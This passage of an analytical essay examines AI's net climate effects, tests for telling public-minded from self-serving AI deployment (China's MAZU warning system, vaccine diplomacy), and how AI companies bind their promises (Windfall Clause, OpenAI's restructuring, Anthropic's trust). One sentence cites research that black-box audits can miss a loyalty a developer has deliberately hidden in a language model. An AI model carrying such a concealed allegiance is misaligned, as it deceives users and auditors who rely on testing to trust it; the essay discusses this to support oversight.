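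Greater efficiency has not stopped this growth. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Google has invested heavily in clean energy and its data centres are becoming more efficient, but Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use and emissions both reached record highs in 2025.

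Most published estimates leave out the emissions that AI use can add through rebound effects or by supporting emission-intensive activities. Stern and colleagues state that they considered neither. Joshi notes that fossil fuel companies use AI to streamline exploration and extract more, in which case increasing an emission-intensive activity is the purpose of the product.

BCG's oil and gas project shows how easily F could outweigh a saving. The company had been losing production to unexpected machine breakdowns, and the new system predicted failures with 87 per cent accuracy. The reported percentages imply that the system covered only about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year, probably a small part of a major company's operations. Fewer breakdowns reduce waste but can also increase oil production. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so about 38 extra barrels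 a day would cancel the highest reported saving of 5,500 tonnes. Degot and colleagues give no output figures, so the project's net effect is unknown.

Suppose a software company sells a forecasting tool to electricity grids and advertises it as a climate product. The company then adapts the tool for an oil producer, where it cuts on-site emissions by a further 5,000 tonnes and raises output by 600 barrels a day. The numbers below are invented and are in thousands of tonnes a year.

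| | Grids only | Grids and oil, all extra oil adds to world use | Grids and oil, half replaces other producers' oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings (S) | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Rebound (R) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Computing (C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra fossil fuel (F) | 0 | 88 | 44 |
| Net saving | 79 | -4 | 40 |

The sign depends on how far other producers cut back when more oil reaches the market, which neither the software company nor its customer can observe directly. In both cases with an oil customer, however, the climate is worse off and the company earns more than if it had sold only to grids. The company advertised a climate product and could have declined the oil contract, so this would meet the definition of capture if it took the contract to strengthen its market position.

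The IEA's figures allow a rough version of the same calculation for the whole world. Full adoption would avoid 1,400 million tonnes of emissions in 2035. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts that year's emissions from all data centres, including those that do no AI work, at about 350 million tonnes, which leaves a net saving of about 1,050 million tonnes. If only a quarter of the potential savings occurred, they would just offset the data centres' emissions.

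Rebound effects could cancel out the remaining savings. For example, the IEA suggests that people might switch from buses and trains to self-driving cars. AI could also speed up economic growth, which the IEA estimates would raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. If the additional energy produced as much carbon as today's average, it would add 350 to 1,400 million tonnes of emissions, and the net result would lie between a saving of 700 million tonnes and an increase of 350 million. The 1,400 million figure is probably too high, because the IEA expects the growth mainly in services and rich countries, which need less energy for each extra dollar of output, and because electricity should be cleaner by then. The growth causing these emissions would also raise incomes.

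Neither end of the range includes F, which seems to have no global estimate. But the IEA finds that energy policy and energy technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth would. The same AI boom could therefore raise emissions in a country that meets the new demand with coal and lower them in one that has already built enough clean power.

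## How to tell broad benefit from self-serving deployment

A company that sells wind forecasts to a grid operator cuts emissions and makes money, so the sale alone does not show which it cares about more. Any builder whose own interest happens to favour the public purpose will behave well whatever its priorities are, so its good conduct shows little about what those priorities are.

Releasing an AI model free of charge can be weak evidence that its builder is public-minded, because a self-serving builder might do the same to attract users. A public-minded builder, in this sense, would put its stated purpose first when that purpose conflicts with its strategic interest, and a self-serving one would put its interest first. Suppose an observer thinks a builder is equally likely to be either, and the builder then releases a free flood model. Suppose also, for illustration, that the observer expects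 90 per cent of public-minded builders and 70 per cent of self-serving ones to do this. Out of 100 builders of each kind, 160 would release the model, and 90 of those would be public-minded. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the release raises the probability that the builder is public-minded from 50 to only 56 per cent.

Suppose instead that the builder keeps serving a rival country during a crisis, and that a public-minded builder would do this 60 per cent of the time and a self-serving one 10 per cent. The same calculation gives a 60 in 70, or 86 per cent, chance that the builder is public-minded.

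Bad conduct can be more informative than good. Only 10 public-minded builders would keep the flood model to themselves, compared with 30 self-serving ones, so withholding it lowers the probability that a builder is public-minded to 25 per cent. Repeated good deeds are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten free releases would raise the probability above 90 per cent if each were independent evidence, but a builder that gave away its first model to attract users would probably give away the next nine for the same reason.

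Five tests can help an outsider find more informative evidence.

| Test | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the system | Every recipient's version and delivery date, refused requests, and measures of need and political ties | Needy countries may also be friendly ones, and some countries never ask |
| Terms of exit and revocation | Contracts, licences, where the system runs and how long a replacement would take | A government can override a contract, and a poor office may be unable to use its right to leave |
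| What the builder gave up | Costs, lost sales and anything the builder got in return | A loss today may be an investment, and a gift that cost nothing can still help |
| Quality across users | Errors, delays and repairs by country and language | Some places are harder to serve well |
| Conduct after interests diverge | Service records from before and after a dispute | Serious disputes are rare, and a builder may have good security reasons to cut someone off |

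### Who receives the system

Researchers who study foreign aid have long asked whether donors favour countries in need or countries that are politically useful. They usually answer with a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the others stay the same:

allocation = a + b × need + c × ties + error

For a flood-warning system, need might be measured by flood deaths per million people, and ties by alliances, investment or votes alongside the builder's government at the United Nations. If b is well above zero, needier countries receive more than other countries with similar ties. If c is well above zero, countries with closer ties receive more than equally needy countries with weaker ties, which can be true even of a donor that also gives more to needier countries.

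Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, found that political and strategic considerations influenced where aid went as much as recipients' economic needs and policies did. Colonial history and political alliances mattered a great deal, but countries that became more democratic also received more aid. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that strategy mattered "much more than" need, so it is less certain how the two compare than that both matter.

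Covid-19 vaccines are a closer parallel to AI warning systems. Nearly all countries needed vaccines that few could make, and China had pledged to make its own a global public good. *Who Gives Covid-19 Vaccinations to Whom and Why?* (Rivera, Gates and Curtin, 2022) compares the doses that several donors each gave to 128 countries. A country with 10 per cent more excess deaths received about 7 per cent more American doses per head and 8 per cent more Chinese ones. But China also gave more to members of its Belt and Road Initiative and to less democratic countries, while the United States favoured Latin America.

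Rivera and colleagues estimate that Belt and Road members received about 28 times as many Chinese vaccine doses per head as similar non-members, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from 2 times to more than 400. They presented these figures on slides for an unfinished paper, so the figures are best treated as provisional. They also found weak signs that COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, gave more to democracies. COVAX used a formula designed for fairness, so a link between donations and politics does not by itself prove that a donor was seeking an advantage.

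Vadlamannati and Jung, in *The political economy of vaccine distribution and China's Belt and Road Initiative*, reached a result less favourable to China. Among about 107 Belt and Road members, those with more Chinese investment in the programme's projects received larger vaccine donations. Poorer countries also received more, but Covid deaths had no detectable effect on donation size. More deaths did make a country more likely to receive at least one delivery, donated or bought.

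The two studies may have different findings on deaths because they measured deaths differently and compared different countries. Vadlamannati and Jung used reported deaths, which miss many victims in countries that test few people. Rivera and colleagues used excess deaths, an estimate of how many more people died than normal. Their sample also included countries outside the Belt and Road, whereas Vadlamannati and Jung compared members with each other. Researchers studying AI warnings would also have to choose between reported and excess deaths, because a country with few weather stations and poor records may also report too few flood deaths.

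Even a clear pattern of deployment can be consistent with both generosity and self-interest. *A friend indeed to friends in need?* found that countries that depended more on China were more likely to get its vaccines than countries that mattered more to China's commercial interests, and that the dependent countries tended to receive donations. The article interprets this as help for friends in need. But a donor seeking political influence would also choose countries that depend on it, since they have the most reason to return the favour.

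Simple counts are even less reliable. Think Global Health's *The Politics of Vaccine Donation and Diplomacy* reported that all but two of the 72 countries to which China had pledged doses belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative. Most developing countries belong to it, so the count alone doesn't show favouritism. If 85 per cent of the eligible countries were members, which is probably close, a random choice of 72 would have included about 61 members. The other nine may reflect favouritism, or members may have had greater need.

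Like China, India favoured countries close to it. According to The Hindu, a paper on India's vaccine diplomacy found that neighbours got priority for donations. Nepal, where India and China compete for influence, received 1.1 million doses, one of India's largest donations.

### MAZU's recipients

The same questions apply to the customised versions of MAZU, China's AI weather-warning system. Global Times' *China's Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026) reported eight recipients by October 2026, presumably Nepal and the seven that Peng named in July.

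The table compares these countries on need and ties. The Chinese weather service (CMA) has said it will prioritize least developed countries and small island states, so the table uses the United Nations' lists of both as they stood at the time of delivery. The last column concerns the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China proposed and 29 countries founded in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its aims include making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

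| Recipient | Main weather hazards | Least developed country or small island state | Belt and Road member | WAICO founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Monsoon and glacial lake floods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Drought, river floods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Djibouti | Drought, flash floods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solomon Islands | Cyclones, floods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nepal | Floods, landslides | Yes | Yes | No |
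| Jordan | Drought, flash floods | No | Yes | No |
| Mongolia | Sandstorms, extreme winters | No | Yes | No |
| Sri Lanka | Monsoon floods, cyclones | No | Yes | No |

The names of the founding countries come from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site about cars and technology, not a usual source for diplomatic news, but its list matches the count of 10 African and 12 Asian founders in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

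Every recipient of MAZU has dangerous weather, but so does nearly every country without it. A proper measure of disaster risk would rank all these countries, for example by expected deaths per million people and the quality of their existing warnings. Half of the recipients belong to one of the CMA's two priority groups. Roughly half of all developing countries do too, so there is no sign yet that the CMA has put these groups first.

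The evidence of political favour is equally thin. If 85 per cent of developing countries are Belt and Road members, eight chosen at random would all be members about 27 per cent of the time. Two recipients helped found WAICO, but eight countries chosen at random from 140 developing countries, 28 of which were founders, would include at least two founders about half the time. Some countries also had MAZU before WAICO existed, so a founder might have joined out of gratitude for the system rather than received it as a reward.

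Eight recipients are also too few for the regression. A common rule of thumb for a yes-or-no outcome is to have about ten recipients for each factor. Need and ties alone would require 20, and population, distance from China and the quality of the local weather service would require more. The data also leave out countries that asked for MAZU without getting it and countries that turned it down. If India doesn't want a Chinese warning system, its absence from the list isn't evidence that China excluded it.

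A full list of the countries testing MAZU through the cloud would be a much better sample. An official cited in *China's early warning system for weather-related disasters deployed in over 40 countries* (Zhang, 2026) evidently included these trials in the total. The list would still be hard to interpret without dates, because a country that received an account within days of a flood is different from one that waited a year.

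The most informative cases would be countries with great need but weak ties to China, or the reverse. Tuvalu and Palau are small island states exposed to storms and rising seas, and both have long had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China claims. If China gave them the same version on the same terms as the Solomon Islands, which switched recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019, that would be good evidence that China put need first. If they didn't receive it, that would be weaker evidence that China did not, since they might not have asked. Nepal is not such a case, because China also had an interest in making their shared border crossing safe.

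The next deliveries may not help much in telling broad benefit from self-interest. Xinhua reported a plan to introduce MAZU in Central Asia in 2026 and 2027. Four of the region's five countries helped found WAICO, so if all five received the system, the number of founders among the recipients would rise from 2 out of 8 to 6 out of 13. But the region also borders China, so cooperation on weather is useful to both sides. China's promise to support 30 countries over five years should eventually provide a better test. If all 30 were Belt and Road members, the probability of that happening by chance would be below 1 per cent.

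### Terms of exit and revocation

Even when a builder provides an AI system out of generosity, the country that receives it can still be worse off if it comes to depend on the system and cannot replace it. A weather office, for example, can estimate this risk by comparing how long the system would keep working after the builder withdrew with how long it would take to replace.

Suppose a hosted language model that translates warnings would stop at once, and the office would need three months to choose another and check its translations. That would leave it without a reliable service for what might be most of a cyclone season. A local copy that stayed accurate enough for a year would prevent the gap. An office can check such estimates by disconnecting the builder's service for a few days in the dry season and seeing what still works.

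MAZU's local box makes it easier for a recipient to leave because it can run without the cloud, but it still needs fresh global data. A recipient would be safest if the box also accepted free data from the European forecasting centre, ECMWF. The most important documents to publish would therefore be the agreements between the CMA and each recipient, including the terms on who can stop the updates, how much notice they must give and whether the recipient can take its own data elsewhere.

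The US export order of June 2026 shows why a contract with the builder is not enough. Foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 waited 19 days to get it back, and penalties in their contracts might not have helped, because many contracts excuse a supplier that has to obey its government. An office could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models within hours, but only if its needs were simple and it had already tested the replacement. The terms were poor for foreign users whether or not the order was justified. Harsh terms can have reasons other than self-interest, such as a builder's need to cut off criminals who misuse a powerful model, but that reason hardly applies to a rainfall model.

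### What the builder gave up

A builder that gives up something valuable to keep a promise provides better evidence of its priorities than one that profits from keeping it. In the earlier sharing model, with A as the builder's gain from exclusive use, sG as its own share of the public benefit and b as its private by-product, its sacrifice is:

sacrifice = A - sG - b

The builder's gain from a deployment is easy to miss, so an outsider needs to know what the recipients supplied in return, such as weather records, users for the builder's cloud services or support for its technical standards.

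The date of a gift also matters. A country gives up far more when it donates vaccine doses while its own citizens are still waiting than when it donates surplus doses a year later. Similarly, a company gives up more by publishing a model that is still the best available than by publishing one it has already replaced. China sold 1.91 billion vaccine doses and donated 284 million, about 13 per cent of the total, according to Vadlamannati and Jung. Most of the donations went to sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, the two poorest regions. Latin America accounted for about half of the purchases but received only 11 per cent of the donations. China seems to have charged the regions that could pay, which brought in revenue without leaving out the poorest ones.

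A sacrifice can also be an investment, as when a company runs a free service at a loss for five years to drive out competitors and then raises the price. And a company's sacrifice for one purpose doesn't necessarily show that it would make one for another. Anthropic lost Pentagon work by insisting on limits to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That is good evidence of its commitment to those limits, but weak evidence of whether it would accept a loss to keep a foreign weather office connected.

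If a builder gives up little to provide a service, recipients should be less confident that the service will continue when circumstances change. That is no reason to refuse it, since a builder can do a lot of good while serving its own interests, as the United States did with GPS.

### Quality across users

Free access to an AI system does little for people who cannot make it work. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, examines what an AI system would have to do to qualify as a digital public good. The Digital Public Goods Alliance gives this label to open-source software, data and other digital products that help meet the UN's development goals and have safeguards for privacy and against harm. No AI system had received the label when the report appeared in July 2026.

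In a foreword to the report, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that "open" describes a system's licence, whereas "public good" describes who benefits. An openly licensed model may be useless to a country without the computers, data and engineers to run it. Openness can also conflict with public benefit, because publishing a dangerous model's weights and training data may make it easier to misuse. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore recommend a short set of mandatory indicators of public value and risk. They also want funders to decide whether to renew funding based on regular reports of results, not just on whether a system once earned the "public good" label.

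Chinese officials call MAZU a public good too. Global Times' *China delivers customized version of MAZU intelligent meteorological early warning system* (2026) quotes an expert at Nepal's weather department calling MAZU's forecasting products "very useful", but judging their benefit requires a published record of missed floods and false alarms.

Comparing quality across countries is harder, because weather is more predictable in some places than in others. One remedy is to compare the builder's model with a foreign one. Suppose a builder's temperature forecasts have an average error of 2.0°C in countries allied with it and 3.0°C elsewhere, a difference of 1.0°C. If a foreign model has errors of 2.1°C and 3.0°C in the same places, geography probably explains most of the difference, and only 0.1°C remains unexplained. If the foreign model's errors are 2.1°C and 2.3°C, the builder has 0.8°C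 to explain.

Comparing a builder's model with a rival's can miss weaknesses they share. Many weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, so two builders' models may both perform poorly over central Africa even if neither builder intended it. A small difference between the models then shows only that the builder is no worse than its rival. The comparison should also cover delays and repairs, since a builder could give everyone equally accurate forecasts but deliver them six hours late to some.

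Outsiders should test the version each country actually receives, not just the one the builder publishes. If two countries have the same model, the same starting data should give nearly identical forecasts, apart from any local adjustments the builder has documented. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that even careful outside testing of language models can miss an allegiance that a developer has deliberately hidden.

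### Conduct after interests diverge

Observers learn most about a builder from how it acts when keeping its promise hurts its own interests. The June 2026 order created such a situation by setting the American government's security concerns against foreign customers' access. But the shutdown is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a public-minded company and a self-serving one would both almost always obey a legal order from their own government. Anthropic's efforts to regain access for its foreign partners were more voluntary, but they also served its commercial interests.

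The order is somewhat better evidence about the government. If a government concerned only with preventing cyberattacks would issue such an order 30 per cent of the time, and one that also wanted an advantage over other countries would do so 50 per cent of the time, then starting from even odds, the order lowers the probability of the purely protective motive to 38 per cent. These numbers are also illustrative, and someone who considered the jailbreak very dangerous would choose different ones. American institutions were the first to regain access to the stronger model, which fits a search for advantage, but the government lifted all the controls after 18 days, which fits a temporary security concern.

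Researchers could check whether a warning system's service changes after a political dispute. In a hypothetical case, a recipient votes against China at the United Nations, and the delay in its MAZU updates then rises from two hours to nine. If delays in other countries rise only from two hours to three over the same period, the dispute may explain the other six hours. A broken cable could also explain them, so researchers would want to see the same pattern in several disputes. They would also need records from before each dispute, which recipients can start keeping as soon as the system arrives.

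Minor disputes are less informative than serious ones, because even a self-serving builder has reason to protect its reputation when little is at stake. If a public-minded builder would maintain service through a small trade quarrel 95 per cent of the time and a self-serving one 80 per cent, seeing a builder do so raises the probability that it is public-minded only from 50 to 54 per cent. A country considering a new system will rarely have seen its builder in a more serious dispute. It should therefore give more weight to the terms, especially whether it could keep issuing warnings if the builder withdrew.

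## Whether companies can bind themselves

Good terms protect a weather office only if the company still honours them once they become inconvenient. A company that promises to share the gains from AI earns goodwill immediately, but any gains are years away and may never come. By the time it has to keep the promise, the company may be rich, its founders may have left, and breaking the promise may be worth far more than it was at the start.

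A company can make a promise sincerely and still want something different later, and people who foresee this have little reason to rely on its word. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

### Four sources of credibility

A company can make a promise more believable in four main ways. It can give up something valuable now, for example by handing shares to a charity or publishing a model's weights, or arrange to lose something later if it breaks the promise. It can also give someone else, such as a court, a trustee or a regulator, the power to enforce the promise, or make a breach visible to outsiders.

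Penalties, enforcers and visibility depend on one another. Let T be what the company would gain by breaking its promise, and L what it would lose if someone enforced the promise, including lost customers and staff. Let d be the chance that anyone notices the breach, and e the chance that someone who notices can and does act. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

d × e × L > T

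If d is 0.8, e is 0.5 and L is $100 million, the expected loss is $40 million, so the company resists a temptation worth $30 million. If its success raises the temptation to $3 billion and d and e stay the same, L has to exceed $7.5 billion. Because the terms multiply, even complete transparency has no deterrent effect if nobody can act on what it reveals.

The formula excludes costs the company has already paid, since breaking the promise would not recover them. But the company cannot take back what it has irrevocably given away, even if it later changes its mind.

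### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, made the most detailed proposal for binding AI companies in advance. A company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. A separate body, the distributor, would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

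The report includes an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets. In its example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share owed | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion on the next $2,412 billion |
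| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2,320 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because the profit is too small |

The company would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the company always keeps more by earning more.

The thresholds are very high. The world economy now produces more than $110 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $110 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's entire revenue for the year to September 2026 at about $35 billion. An AI company could therefore become very influential without owing anything. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that their clause shares profits but leaves the technology under private control.

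The high thresholds were meant to make signing cheap. O'Keefe and his co-authors calculated that if a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, the pledge would have cost it about $650 million in present value, with future payments discounted by 10 per cent a year. By the same method, the pledge would cost about $1.4 trillion if those payments were only five years away and the chance of owing them were 50 per cent. A company would then have a strong reason to refuse to sign, or to look for a way out if it had already signed.

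A company could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or parent company that never signed the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the contract could bind the parent and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. Selling the AI to an outsider would not help much, because the proceeds would count as profit. These measures work well against standard methods of tax avoidance, but less well against a company that keeps its profits low by reinvesting almost everything while its owners grow rich from the rising share price. Basing the payments on the company's market value would catch this, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

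Enforcement is a harder problem. Any company that owed large sums under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend its opponents in court or put pressure on judges and lawmakers, so the clause would become harder to enforce as the sum owed grew. The proposed remedies include choosing courts with broad jurisdiction, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. These would help in an ordinary dispute, but O'Keefe and his co-authors admit that they could not guarantee that the law would be enforced against such a company.

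The clause could also put responsible companies at a disadvantage, because investors would prefer a rival that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that the company could pay in shares instead of cash, and sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This would make it easier to raise money, but the new investors would be paid before the public. AI companies raise so much money that there could be many such investors. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026.

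No AI company appears to have signed the pledge. O'Keefe and his co-authors thought companies might sign to please employees, customers and governments. They also warned that the pledge would become harder to obtain as large profits became more likely, and six years later that warning seems correct.

### OpenAI from charity to corporation

OpenAI limited its profits before anyone asked it to sign a Windfall Clause. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit aiming to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter set no penalty for breaking these promises and gave no outsider the power to enforce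 them.

In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company that it controlled. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The OpenAI nonprofit's control of the company failed its first serious test in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and the directors who had pushed for his removal lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but much of the company's value lay in employees who could leave.

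Gioino's article describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare this episode with one at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them, gave the partner permanent rights in Israel and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that both boards hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they show that a board protecting a mission can be legally in the right and still lose control of the organisation.

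OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors and owns about a quarter of the corporation. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares.

Suppose the old caps had limited all other claims on OpenAI to a total of $1 trillion. At the $852 billion valuation of May 2026, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps, whereas a quarter of the company was worth about $213 billion. At $5 trillion, the caps would have given it $4 trillion, whereas a quarter stake would be worth $1.25 trillion. Under these assumptions, the exchange benefits the foundation if the company is worth less than about $1.33 trillion and leaves it increasingly worse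 off above that. The foundation also received a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which restores some of the loss. Even so, OpenAI had made its original promise for the case of extreme success, and the change weakened the promise in that case.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based, set conditions before they let the company restructure. Under Delaware's terms, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A foundation committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

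These conditions are more credible than the charter because a public official can act on them. But nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so the directors are mostly overseeing themselves. Fried also told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement should the structure hurt its plans to sell shares to the public. The conditions concern safety and control, and do not oblige OpenAI to provide anything to a particular country or group of people.

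### The Musk lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in August 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust.

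After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had made a binding promise to remain a charity, which it denied, or whether it had broken one.

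Musk had three years to sue, so the alleged breach had to date from August 2021 or later. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued for an earlier date, pointing to the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profit. His lawyer plans to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

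When a company changes in small steps, it is difficult to know when to sue. A donor who had gone to court in 2019 would probably have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge and that profits were still capped. By the time the change was unmistakable, a court could find that the time limit for suing had started running years before. A promise with a clear trigger, such as a cap that only a named outsider can lift, would avoid much of this argument.

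The case also shows how few people can enforce a mission. OpenAI's stated beneficiary is humanity, but members of the public generally cannot sue over how an American charity uses its assets. Musk could try because he was a donor and, as the world's richest man, could afford the lawsuit. He also owned a competing AI company, which let OpenAI's lawyers present the suit as an attack by a rival. Attorneys general are better placed to sue, and California's has ten years to bring such a case. But they answer to their own states, and a flood-prone country abroad can do little more than ask them to act.

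### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company considered this legal form insufficient because it permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Once a company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so a charity could in principle buy the right to sue, but shareholders who would lose money if the company kept its promise are unlikely to enforce it.

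Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The trust elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it chooses could.

The trust's control of the board has been weaker in practice. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026. One of them resigned the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, so the vacancy shows slowness more than a lack of power.

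The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 describes five classes of stock, which separate money from votes.

| Holder | Class | Financial claim | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | T (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| The seven founders | F (one share) | None | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Other employees | E | None | Certain limited matters |
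| Public investors | A | Yes | At most 49.9%, shared with other holders of this class |
| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | N | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share lapses, so a hostile buyer could not quickly replace them all.

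These arrangements make it easier for Anthropic to keep an expensive promise. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports a warning to investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose. Anyone who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim they were surprised by such a decision. However, the arrangements allow Anthropic to put the public first without requiring it to.

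### Who can overrule the trust

A trust gives weak protection if its own company can abolish it, and Anthropic's critics have worried about this from the start. The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

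Fried sees the same provision as a strength, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will avoid confrontations like those that ended badly at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. This is a good argument that the trust will survive, but a weaker one that it will hold the company to its mission, because investors are most likely to use their power when the mission costs them the most.

The share offering has since shifted power from investors to founders. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees' voting power increases with the number of shares they have pledged to charity and depends on almost nothing else. That seems a better safeguard than weighting votes by wealth, though these employees still work for the founders.

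Outsiders still cannot check all of this. As of early October, loops found no clause in Anthropic's corporate charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trustees must receive advance notice of some decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Publishing the agreement would do Anthropic little harm and would let outsiders judge how strong the promise is.

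### Money already set aside

The most tangible part of Anthropic's promise is a gift of stock. Anthropic placed 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price of $83 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), they were worth about $70 billion. If the fund cannot return the shares, a later board cannot take back this part of the promise. The gift's value also grows with the company's, so there is no need to define a windfall.

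The founders have also each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, totalling about 1.7 billion shares, so the pledges were worth roughly $113 billion at the offering price. The pledges remain promises until the founders hand over the shares. But the founders have one less reason to delay, because under the voting arrangement their control does not depend on how many shares they own.

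Both gifts could do a lot of good, including for people who never use Claude, but neither gives the recipients a say in what Anthropic builds or whom it serves. A country could receive a generous grant for its hospitals and still lose access to the model that translates its storm warnings.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Since October 2026, AI companies have also begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot block them. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own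 findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

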